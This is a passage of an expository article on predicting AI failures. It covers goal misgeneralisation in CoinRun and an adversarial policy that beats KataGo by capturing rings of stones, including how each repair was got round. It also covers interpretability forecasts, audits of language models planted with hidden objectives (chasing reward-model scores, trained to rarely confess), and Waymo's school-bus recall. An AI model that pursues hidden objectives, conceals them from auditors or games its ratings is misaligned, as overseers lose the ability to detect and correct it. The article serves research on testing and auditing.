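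This account is incomplete. Across agents, the preference between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in the preference between the yellow gem and the red line, less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so shape may have played a part in its choices. In a separate set of 512 agents, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

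The researchers again gained their insight after the failure was known, and without reading the networks' parameters. They combined knowledge of the image format with many retraining runs and millions of test episodes. Like *Start Making Sense(s)*, they warn that an explanation of one trained network may not hold for another that differs only in its seed.

### Later attempts to prevent or predict the failure

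Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and used their company's algorithm to produce two candidate goals that fitted its training. A person then looked at one picture for each candidate and picked the coin. After further training, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins, against 59.13% for the ordinary agent. Armstrong and colleagues describe the problem as solved in their subtitle, which overstates the result because the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot readily check it. Still, the person could choose the intended goal without understanding the network, once both possible goals had been pointed out.

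Other researchers have changed what training optimises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for high average reward, the usual aim, with training for low regret, which is the difference between the best reward an agent could have earned in a level and the reward it did earn. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1 of every 1,000 training levels, and an agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident in 55% of those. Its average reward is only 0.045% below perfect (0.001 × 0.45), and training may never close a gap that small. If training instead minimises the largest expected regret in any level, the agent's regret in levels where it misses the coin counts the same however rare those levels are.

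The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomised levels, though they did not always find the policy the theory requires. These methods can only select levels the generator can produce, so if it always puts the coin at the end, there is no high-regret level to find.

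The same ambiguity can arise when people train a system to judge computer code. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns from labels marking code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what label a human engineer would give it. These predictions differ on code written to fool the engineer, where people would most want to know which one the agent had learned.

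*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether people can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training. The researchers compared over 100 training procedures, many more than the earlier studies, and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Studying the training history rather than the finished network suits CoinRun, because the cause of the agent's failure was visible in the level generator.

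*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that has to work out a hidden rule matching shapes to buckets. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the agent's internal signals into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these features matched particular steps in the agent's strategy, which was to try a bucket and switch if the feedback was bad. The researchers extracted the features after training, in a task whose hidden structure they already knew. CoinRun's researchers knew their game equally well in 2020, and the coin signal they found was real, but they could not predict from it where the agent would go when the coin moved.

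## A Go program stronger than any human that loses to a weak opponent

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that loses to amateurs but beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. Nobody disputes that KataGo's objective is to win the game. Unlike CoinRun's levels, Go also offers no substitute goal to learn, because winning means the same thing in training and in use. KataGo lost because it misjudged one rare arrangement of stones, and its developer and several research teams have tried to explain and repair that mistake.

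### How KataGo chooses a move

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills them all captures the group.

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, has a neural network with two main outputs. The policy output gives each possible move a probability, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, KataGo searches ahead by following a promising series of moves to a position it hasn't examined, evaluating that position with the network, and updating its estimates for the moves that led there. It repeats this many times and then usually plays the move it has examined most.

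KataGo learns by playing against itself. The training algorithm adjusts the policy output towards the moves the search preferred and the value output towards the actual results of the games. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. By the time of the experiments, the network without search played about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. When it searched 4,096 positions per move, KataGo was much stronger than the best humans.

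### An opponent trained to find blunders

Wang and colleagues trained a second network by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The second network used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to KataGo's parameters. Its own parameters started at random values, so the researchers matched it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

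The first attacker the researchers trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker had left a few stones in KataGo's territory, so KataGo got no points there under the rules it was set to use. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

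When they repeated the training against the protected KataGo, the new attacker found a different weakness. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it examined only 600 positions per move.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

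KataGo had the passing rule in the first two sets of games but not in the last two. Without the rule, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when it searched 4,096 positions per move. The last two percentages come from so few games that they could easily be ten points too high or too low. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware, so few people could use that much search as a defence.

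The attacker is a poor Go player. It ranked at about the level of a novice over more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a member of the research team who was new to Go beat it. A rating describes a player's strength with a single number, which works as long as players who beat strong opponents also beat weak ones. Ratings therefore could not have predicted that KataGo would lose to this attacker.

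### The ring that looks safe

The attacker starts by building a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's own stones join up into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

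People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the attacker's games. Playing without help from a computer, Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start.

More search helps only partly, because the search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the capture lies beyond those positions, the network still rates the ring as safe. In games the attacker won against a version with little search, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the ring, compared with 8.4 moves against a version that searched 10 million positions. If a player has ten moves worth considering at each turn, looking two moves further means examining 100 times as many sequences. Searching 500,000 positions was enough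 for KataGo to find a winning move in eight of ten positions from games against an earlier attacker. But in five positions from games in which it had searched a million, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion.

### What the activations showed

Wang and colleagues investigated why KataGo misjudged rings by comparing pairs of nearly identical boards, sometimes differing only in the colour of one stone. The ring was complete on one board and broken on the other, but this barely affected the score and didn't change which groups were safe or which moves were best. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently.

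The researchers then looked at the network's activations, the intermediate values it calculates to produce its outputs. Each of its roughly 40 layers produces a set of grids, called channels, with one value for each point on the board. In layer 26, breaking the ring changed two or three of the 256 channels across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original network and a later version that had trained on ring positions. Moving a stone when the ring was broken both before and after the move had no such effect, so the channels were responding to the ring rather than to any small change.

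This narrowed down where to look but did not explain the mistake. The original and retrained networks already differed noticeably around layer 21, and the researchers say the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause. They suggest intervening on these channels but report no such experiment. An edit like the one that removed the CoinRun agent's buzzsaw signal could show whether the channels cause the misjudgement or merely reflect it, but it would not explain how the network comes to misjudge a ring of stones as safe.

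Wu suspects that KataGo's network counts the same liberty more than once when a group forms a ring. The network is convolutional, so most of its layers combine the values at each point with those at neighbouring points, and information about a liberty travels along a group step by step. In a ring, that information can go all the way round and return to where it started. A ring with four liberties might therefore look as if it had eight, which is usually enough to be safe.

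In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a Go forum thread, RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know this without reverse-engineering the network. "Definitely it's not proven!" Wu replied. Most of his evidence came from experiments on the network's behaviour. KataGo has an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. Wu changed positions one detail at a time and found that the large error appeared when a new connection closed a ring, but not after other changes. He added that a colleague had done some unpublished work on the activations, and that the details of the mechanism were still missing.

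Wu also wrote that he had seen the same misjudgement in other Go programs in 2020 or 2021, before anyone trained the attacker, so he had found the fault without fully understanding the internals. But nobody seems to have known that a weak player could produce such rings in almost every game. Even a complete understanding of KataGo's network would not have settled whether one could, because that also depends on what an opponent can get KataGo to do.

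### Repairs that new attackers got around

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions that contained rings. He prepared some of these positions by hand, including pairs in which the same group had different numbers of liberties. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games against a version of KataGo using a modest amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. In a sample game the attacker still captured a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

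*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later repairs. A new attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Its win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was examining 65,536 positions per move.

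The researchers also tried to prepare KataGo for new attacks by alternating nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. With a little search, each repaired version usually beat the attacker it had just been trained against. But the last attacker still won 42% of games against the final version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers then trained a new attacker from an earlier starting point, using less than 5% of the computing used for the final version. It won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the repairs had made KataGo harder to beat, at least for attackers trained with so little computing.

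A repair based on examples can fail in this way because more than one rule may fit the examples, a problem called underspecification. Suppose the network does count liberties twice around a ring. Training could teach it to count each liberty once, or to lower its estimate whenever it detects a small ring near a corner. If all the examples are small rings near corners, both rules fit them equally well, but a network that learned the second rule will still misjudge a large ring on the side. This account fits what happened to KataGo, but nobody has identified the rule that the repaired networks learned. They may just have needed many more examples, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might work.

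The rule against early passing worked because people could state exactly when a pass is safe. KataGo also has hand-written code for ladders, long chains of forced moves that beginners learn to read but Go networks often get wrong. The code gives the network the answer as an extra input. Such repairs require someone to know about the fault and be able to write down the correct answer for every case.

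### Is the weakness explained or removed?

Many people suspected convolution, because it fits Wu's account of liberties being counted twice. To test this, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but lost 78% of games to an attacker that captured rings, even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. A commenter who had blamed convolutions on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Beyond the Board* conceded that they seemed to have been wrong.

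The experiment shows that the fault can occur without convolution, though different types of network could develop it in different ways. Tseng and colleagues name self-play training as a likely remaining candidate for the cause. When a program practises against itself, its opponent also misjudges rings and may never learn to attack them, in which case the mistake would not lose it games. The researchers did not test this by training a similar program without self-play.

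Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers. They compared a small mixed network with a convolutional one of the same depth in 720 games that began from 24 openings already containing rings. The original attacker succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. That is a large improvement, but the attacker had trained against KataGo. The researchers did not train a new one against their own network, and the earlier repairs had also looked good until someone trained a new attacker against them.

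*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists KataGo's exploitability among the imperfections of such programs, but it cites the earlier attacks and did not repeat them. As of autumn 2026, apparently no one has published an explanation of how the network makes the mistake or shown that any strong Go program can withstand newly trained attackers.

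### Good on average, bad at worst

KataGo's defenders can answer that it fails only against someone who sets out to make it fail. People were right to expect it to beat humans playing ordinary Go on even terms. Many amateurs and professionals had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, but The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he started with a two-stone advantage. Before the match he said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

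That expectation concerns average performance. Let w(o) be KataGo's chance of beating opponent o, and P(o) the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Then

average = Σ P(o) × w(o)

worst case = min w(o)

Suppose that 1 opponent in 10,000 knows how to capture rings and always wins, while all the others always lose. KataGo then wins 99.99% of its games on average, but 0% against its worst-case opponent. A tester who plays it against 1,000 random opponents has a 90% chance of meeting nobody who knows the method. If the method then becomes public and one opponent in five uses it, KataGo's average drops to 80% even though KataGo hasn't changed. The average predicts results well only while the mix of opponents stays the same, and opponents who want to win have a reason to learn the method.

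Judging every system only by its worst case would be too strict. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends also measuring the average result against the worst share of attackers, using a larger share where failures matter less. In the example, KataGo would still win 99% of its games against the worst 1% of opponents. The paper also reports that the strongest attacks on one defence often fail against another, so testers have to develop attacks for each system. Operators can train such attackers before release, which may reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, although a better attacker might still find faults that these miss.

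KataGo's good average performance should reassure a student who uses it to review ordinary games. The same applies to a program that forecasts electricity demand, as long as conditions stay similar and an occasional error does little harm, because nobody is choosing the weather to make the forecast fail.

The rarity of such situations should not reassure a bank that uses a network to detect fraud, or a firm whose trading program faces rivals who profit from its mistakes. Keeping the network secret would offer limited protection, because Pelrine had only game records to learn from and the method also worked against Leela Zero, a different Go program. Where a single error can injure someone, a rare situation is dangerous even if nobody creates it on purpose. A repair can fail there too, as it did when Waymo tried to fix how its robotaxis responded to stopped school buses.

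## Experiments that try to predict behaviour from a network's internals

The researchers who studied the internals of the CoinRun and KataGo networks used their findings to explain decisions, not to forecast what the networks would do in unfamiliar situations. A forecast is a stricter test of understanding because it can turn out to be wrong. In several recent studies, researchers have made such forecasts from a network's internals or asked investigators to find a behaviour that someone had planted in a model. How useful the internals are depends partly on how much people can predict from behaviour alone.

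### What past behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how well an observer who has watched an agent in one environment can predict its choices in another. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model (a set of beliefs about what causes what) and that it picks the action with the best expected result according to that model. They also assume that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the first environment. The observer knows how often each action led to each outcome there but cannot see the world model.

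The example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient, which the observer can't tell apart.

| Kind of patient | Healthy blood pressure | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so B is the better choice on average. Suppose a hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all healthy blood pressure. Nothing changes for kinds 1 and 4. But nobody has seen how either treatment works in the other three kinds when their blood pressure is healthy.

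If B worked in none of those three kinds and A worked in all of them, B would help 40% of patients and A 80%. If instead B worked in all three and A in none, B would help 100% and A 20%. B's advantage over A could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. A system that ranked A higher and one that ranked B higher would have behaved identically so far, but they would now prescribe different treatments.

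In a case this simple, the theorem says that the observer can rule out A only if

b − a > 1 − q

Here q is the share of patients whose blood pressure was already healthy, b is the share of all patients who had healthy blood pressure and for whom B worked, and a is the same share for A. In the example, b − a is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is less than 1 − q = 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out A. If 90% of patients had already had healthy blood pressure, an advantage for B of just over 10 percentage points would have been enough to rule out A. Past behaviour is therefore most informative about situations that were already common.

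The theorem limits only what people can learn by watching an agent where it already works. They can still test it elsewhere. For example, a tester can describe a patient on the second drug to the system and see which treatment it picks. But someone has to think of the second drug, and some situations are too dangerous or complicated to set up. In those situations, a person who could read the system's beliefs would have an advantage. Bellot and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether an agent's decisions are fair or harmful according to its own world model.

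These results do not guarantee that anyone can find such beliefs in a network, and there may be no consistent model under which a real system always chooses the best action.

A related theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows that no training method that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to make the system report its beliefs honestly, even if developers never misjudge an answer.

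### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether a network's internals can be used to predict its behaviour on new inputs when its observed behaviour is not enough to do so. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in modern language models, to judge whether strings of brackets are correctly matched, as "(())" is and "()))" is not.

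Two rules fitted all the training examples. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Only the counting rule accepts a string such as "))((", and the researchers kept all such strings out of the training data.

Every network judged at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly, but their answers differed on 1,000 strings like "))((". Sixty-six networks accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 followed a rule the researchers had not planned, accepting a string if it began with an opening bracket. These networks can't have relied on that rule for ordinary strings, because it misjudges half of the incorrect ones, and their answers on ordinary strings did not reveal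 it.

The researchers then tried to predict each network's rule from how it processed ordinary strings. Transformers contain attention heads, components that set how much weight each input symbol receives. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Only the nesting rule depends on this distinction, so the researchers predicted that networks with such a head would follow that rule on unfamiliar strings.

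Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, this forecast was right for 96% of those that had such a head. But about a third of the networks that mostly followed the nesting rule had no such head, so not finding one was weaker evidence.

Li and colleagues also tested the forecast on networks they had set aside. They measured how often it ranked a network that followed the nesting rule above one that did not, where guessing scores 50%. The forecast from the heads scored 85%. A forecast from only the training settings, such as the number of layers, scored 95%, so someone who knew how similar networks had turned out could predict better without looking inside. But when the researchers set aside all the networks that shared a combination of settings, the forecast from the settings dropped to 54%, while the forecast from the heads scored 73%.

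The second experiment used 79 larger networks, with about 19 million parameters each, that turned English statements into questions. A network can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. In the training sentences these were always the same word, but they differ in "the cat that doesn't purr does sleep". Some networks had a head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary, and 76% of these mostly moved that verb, which is the correct one. Knowing about the head improves the prediction only modestly, because the paper's figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 networks mostly moved the correct verb.

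### A pattern that works against the rule it predicts

To test whether the heads caused the behaviour they predicted, Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket networks weight all the symbols it could see equally. This removed the patterns but left the rest of the network unchanged.

One type of head had consistently given more weight to the positions that broke the nesting rule. Networks with these heads followed the rule less closely after the change, which suggests that they had been using the information. Another type had switched between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ended. This pattern was a good sign that a network followed the rule, but networks with these heads followed the rule more closely once the pattern was gone.

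A sign can help predict something without causing it. A fire engine outside a house is good evidence of a fire, even though its crew is trying to put it out. Li and colleagues suggest that the second type of head may be a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

Removing the patterns reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but it substantially changed the networks' answers to unfamiliar strings. An edit's small effect on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that the edited part doesn't matter on unfamiliar ones.

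In the networks that formed questions, removing the predictive heads' patterns had almost no effect. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that a reversal is possible, not as a general result. They also cite work in which finding causes did help. Huang and co-authors (2025) found that internal features that cause a model's behaviour on familiar data predict its errors on unfamiliar data better than features that do not. Gurnee and co-authors (2026) studied attention patterns in a model performing a counting task, devised a specific way to mislead the model, and showed that it worked.

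### Searching for a planted behaviour

Nobody can list all the rules that a large language model might have learned, so researchers often test their methods on models in which someone has planted a known behaviour. In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are programs that rate a language model's answers during training.

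*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the model's objective by inspecting features they had extracted from it with sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques involved, so the teams' success is not evidence for this tool alone.

*AuditBench* (2026) compares such tools more directly. The researchers planted a behaviour in each model and counted how often an AI agent identified it using different tools. The most successful tools used only the models' inputs and outputs.

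Tools that read the internals helped with some models. One group of models had learned the behaviour from invented documents and then been through training that made confessions rare. For this group, five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The tools made little difference for models that had learned from sample conversations. Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, showed up in ordinary answers, so an auditor could notice them without examining the internals.

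Szablewski and colleagues asked how much such results depend on the way people plant the behaviour. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks. Some models made false claims about baking cakes, some favoured Italian food, and some mentioned submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

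The models differed much more in how easily people could read the quirk from their internals. One tool, an activation oracle, was a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal signals. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, using signals from prompts unrelated to the quirk.

They then trained further models to imitate the answers of the original ones. These models showed their quirks about as often as the originals, but the oracle's success rate fell to 16.3%. It was 5.6% for models that imitated originals trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

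No training method consistently produced the most readable models. Adding unrelated training material, which could be expected to hide a quirk, made the oracle clearly less successful in only two of eight comparisons, more successful in two, and little different in the other four. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped in Anthropic's game, gave so little usable information about these models that the researchers left them out of the main results.

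The oracle did find information that was missing from the models' answers to the same kind of prompts. A language model given only such answers could rarely identify the quirk. However, this comparison favours the internals because the researchers excluded models whose answers revealed the quirk too easily. A tester might also have spotted the quirk in one of the food models just by asking it for dinner suggestions.

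Two findings suggest less success with real models. The oracle generally worked better when it could compare a model with the version from before the quirk, which an auditor may not have. The researchers also tried a more realistic training method, working the quirk into data from the model's original training, and this usually produced some of the least readable models. If unwanted behaviours arise in a similar way, tests with planted behaviours make the tools look better than they are.

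### When an edit has a larger effect than the network

Researchers often check an interpretation by editing a network and watching its output, as they did with the CoinRun agent's buzzsaw signal. They can also copy part of a model's internal state from one input to another. For example, if copying part of a language model's state from a negative film review to a positive one makes the model describe the positively reviewed film as "terrible" instead of "great", that part seems to carry the judgement. Researchers usually treat a larger change in the output as stronger evidence.

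In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examined methods that use training to find which part of a network's internal state to copy. Copying the part these methods find often changes the output more than copying the whole state, which includes that part. In one small language model, copying a single learned direction (a weighted combination of the numbers in the state) moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire review.

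Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up:

effect of the whole = effect of the part + effect of the rest

If copying the whole state moves the model's preference by 10 points and copying the learned part moves it by 30, copying the rest must move it by −20. The method has selected a part whose effect the rest of the state would normally partly offset.

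This happens mainly because the objective people usually give the method rewards a larger change in the output, even one larger than the network would produce by itself. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead rewarded the method for matching the network's own change, most of the excess disappeared. They showed this for the last internal state before the output in fourteen models.

The method is also a learned system, and its objective leaves out something people wanted. Researchers who trust its results without checking them could badly overestimate how much the chosen part affects the model's normal behaviour. They can guard against this by also copying the whole state and comparing the two effects.

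### The case for testing behaviour

In the bracket experiment, anyone who had thought of both rules could more easily find out which one a network followed by typing in "))((" and seeing whether the network accepted it.

Cherep and colleagues want researchers to design such tests systematically. They imagine, for example, a customer-service agent that gets good ratings by immediately offering compensation to everyone who complains. A tester could vary the complaints and see whether the agent's response changes. If it never does, the agent is probably following a simple script, and the tester can discover this without access to its network.

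They also describe an experiment in which some of the same researchers altered shopping websites before AI agents saw them. The researchers changed one detail at a time, such as a price or a rating, so they could tell what caused a change in the agents' choices. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every kind of detail tested.

In another of their examples, a simple program that produced a fixed rhythm did about as well on standard tests of simulated walking as controllers trained by reinforcement learning. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers did much worse, but the simple program kept working because it did not use the sensors.

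Someone still has to choose the test conditions. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that a system may have an ability that tests fail to detect. They suggest using tests to find a pattern of behaviour and then examining the internals to learn how the network produces it.

Researchers can also use the two methods in the other order. Someone who noticed that a network's heads tracked misplaced brackets might think of the nesting rule, and then of a string to test it. This would usually be better than relying on the heads alone, because a test can expose a wrong interpretation. If nobody can run the test, the interpretation may be the best evidence available, but there is no direct way to check it.

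### Explanations that a model writes itself

Language models can also explain their own answers, though these explanations are part of a model's output, not a view of its internals. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and argues that models' explanations do help.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran such a test with people and with two language models as judges. Participants saw a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a modified version, once without the model's explanation and once with it. For example, the original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the modified one whether it could outrun a sports car.

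Explanations improved predictions by both people and judges. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15, partly because the stronger one already predicted well without help. Some of the improvement may have come from the judges being more willing to guess, since they could apparently decline to answer. Without explanations, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

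*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether a language model's explanations of its unusual behaviours and mistakes help predict what it would do if the prompt changed. The researchers asked five language models to make these predictions from transcripts. Adding the original model's explanation did not improve their predictions. The researchers then trained models to explain themselves. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were often confident, specific and wrong.

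The difference may come from the types of question. An explanation of a factual answer often states facts that also help with the next question, even if it does not describe how the model reached its answer. An explanation of an odd mistake has to identify its cause. Operators most need help predicting mistakes, so the second study is closer to their problem.

### From small networks to large ones

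The bracket networks had at most 153,000 parameters. Li and colleagues trained hundreds of them, knew the two intended rules in advance, and had inputs on which the rules gave different answers. They expect this kind of forecast to be harder for larger models, where individual attention heads matter less and people do not know which rules to look for.

Some evidence suggests that internals could help predict the behaviour of other networks. In image classifiers, certain geometric properties of the internal signals correlate with good results on ordinary tests, but *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) notes that it is less clear whether this holds under distribution shift. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues for using internals to anticipate behaviour on unfamiliar data, but describes detecting failures on such data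 as a significant challenge for current methods.

Studying the training process, as Biderman and colleagues recommend, can also improve predictions. They cite earlier work on language models in which snapshots taken during training were better than smaller finished models at predicting how much text the finished model would memorise. In the bracket experiment, too, training settings were the best predictor of a network's behaviour if researchers had already seen how similar networks behaved.

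These experiments give limited support to Amodei's claim that developers cannot predict harmful behaviour because they do not understand their models' mechanisms. In small networks, examining the internals improved forecasts when neither ordinary behaviour nor experience with the same training settings was enough. In billion-parameter models, it helped researchers find some planted quirks, but how often it helped depended heavily on the planting method. Gurnee and co-authors succeeded in misleading a model, which is encouraging but is a single case. Amodei's claim would have stronger support if investigators repeatedly used a large model's internals to predict harmful behaviour that nobody had planted and that other investigators, with equal time for testing, had missed.

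## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

When engineers repair a system, they predict that the failure will stop because they have found and removed its cause. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, made such a prediction in November 2025, when it updated software that had let its driverless cars pass stopped school buses. More violations followed, and a year later the federal regulator was still trying to find out why.

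Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. The stop arm, a folding stop sign on the left side of the bus, protects children who may be about to cross the road.

### From an Atlanta video to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator inside came out of a side street in Atlanta and approached a stopped school bus from the side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

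The local television station WXIA broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). On 17 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened already.

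School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses, and the district's police mailed a ticket to the owner of any vehicle that passed a bus illegally. On 5 November, Waymo assured the district that it had updated its software to solve the problem. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the school year began in August, including five after Waymo's assurance. In one violation, a car drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

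Those five violations don't prove the update failed, because Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November and some of the cars may still have been running the old software. But if they were, Waymo had told the district too early that the problem was solved.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, e-mailed Waymo to ask whether it would suspend service during those hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused to suspend service (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

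Waymo agreed to a recall, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported on 5 December. The company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. No car had to go to a garage, because Waymo owned them all and had finished updating them more than three weeks earlier. In the filing, Waymo stated what it believed had gone wrong and what it had done about it.

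### A car that moves out of the way

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to two parts of the software. One keeps the car from blocking vehicles with priority, including public buses and school buses. The other predicts what other road users intend to do. The first part had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. Then Waymo changed its prediction method in a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

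With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The feature then moved the car forward to clear the path, even though the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The remedy gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over clearing the path.

People wanted both things from the car, which usually don't conflict. An engineer reviewing the feature alone would have thought it a sensible courtesy to buses, and tests of the new predictions alone might have shown that they were better on average. Knight Capital's old trading code had also done no harm until a change elsewhere switched it on.

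The recall report does not say which of these parts Waymo trained and which it wrote by hand. Neural networks are commonly used to predict what other road users will do, and Waymo's researchers described one called MotionLM in 2023. It generates the likely movements of several road users step by step, much as a language model generates words. In December 2025, the company publicly described trained models that interpret sensor data, predict what other road users will do and propose a path, along with a separate layer that checks the path. Neither description shows which software was running in the cars that passed the buses.

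If the prediction was learned and the priority rule was hand-written, someone who read the rule could have predicted what the car would do once it calculated that it was blocking a bus, but not how often the new predictions would lead to that calculation. To find that out, they would have had to run the new release on recordings of stopped school buses. Waymo's report mentions "successful validation" of the remedy but gives no details of the tests, and it doesn't explain why the tests before the August release missed the problem.

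### Violations after the update

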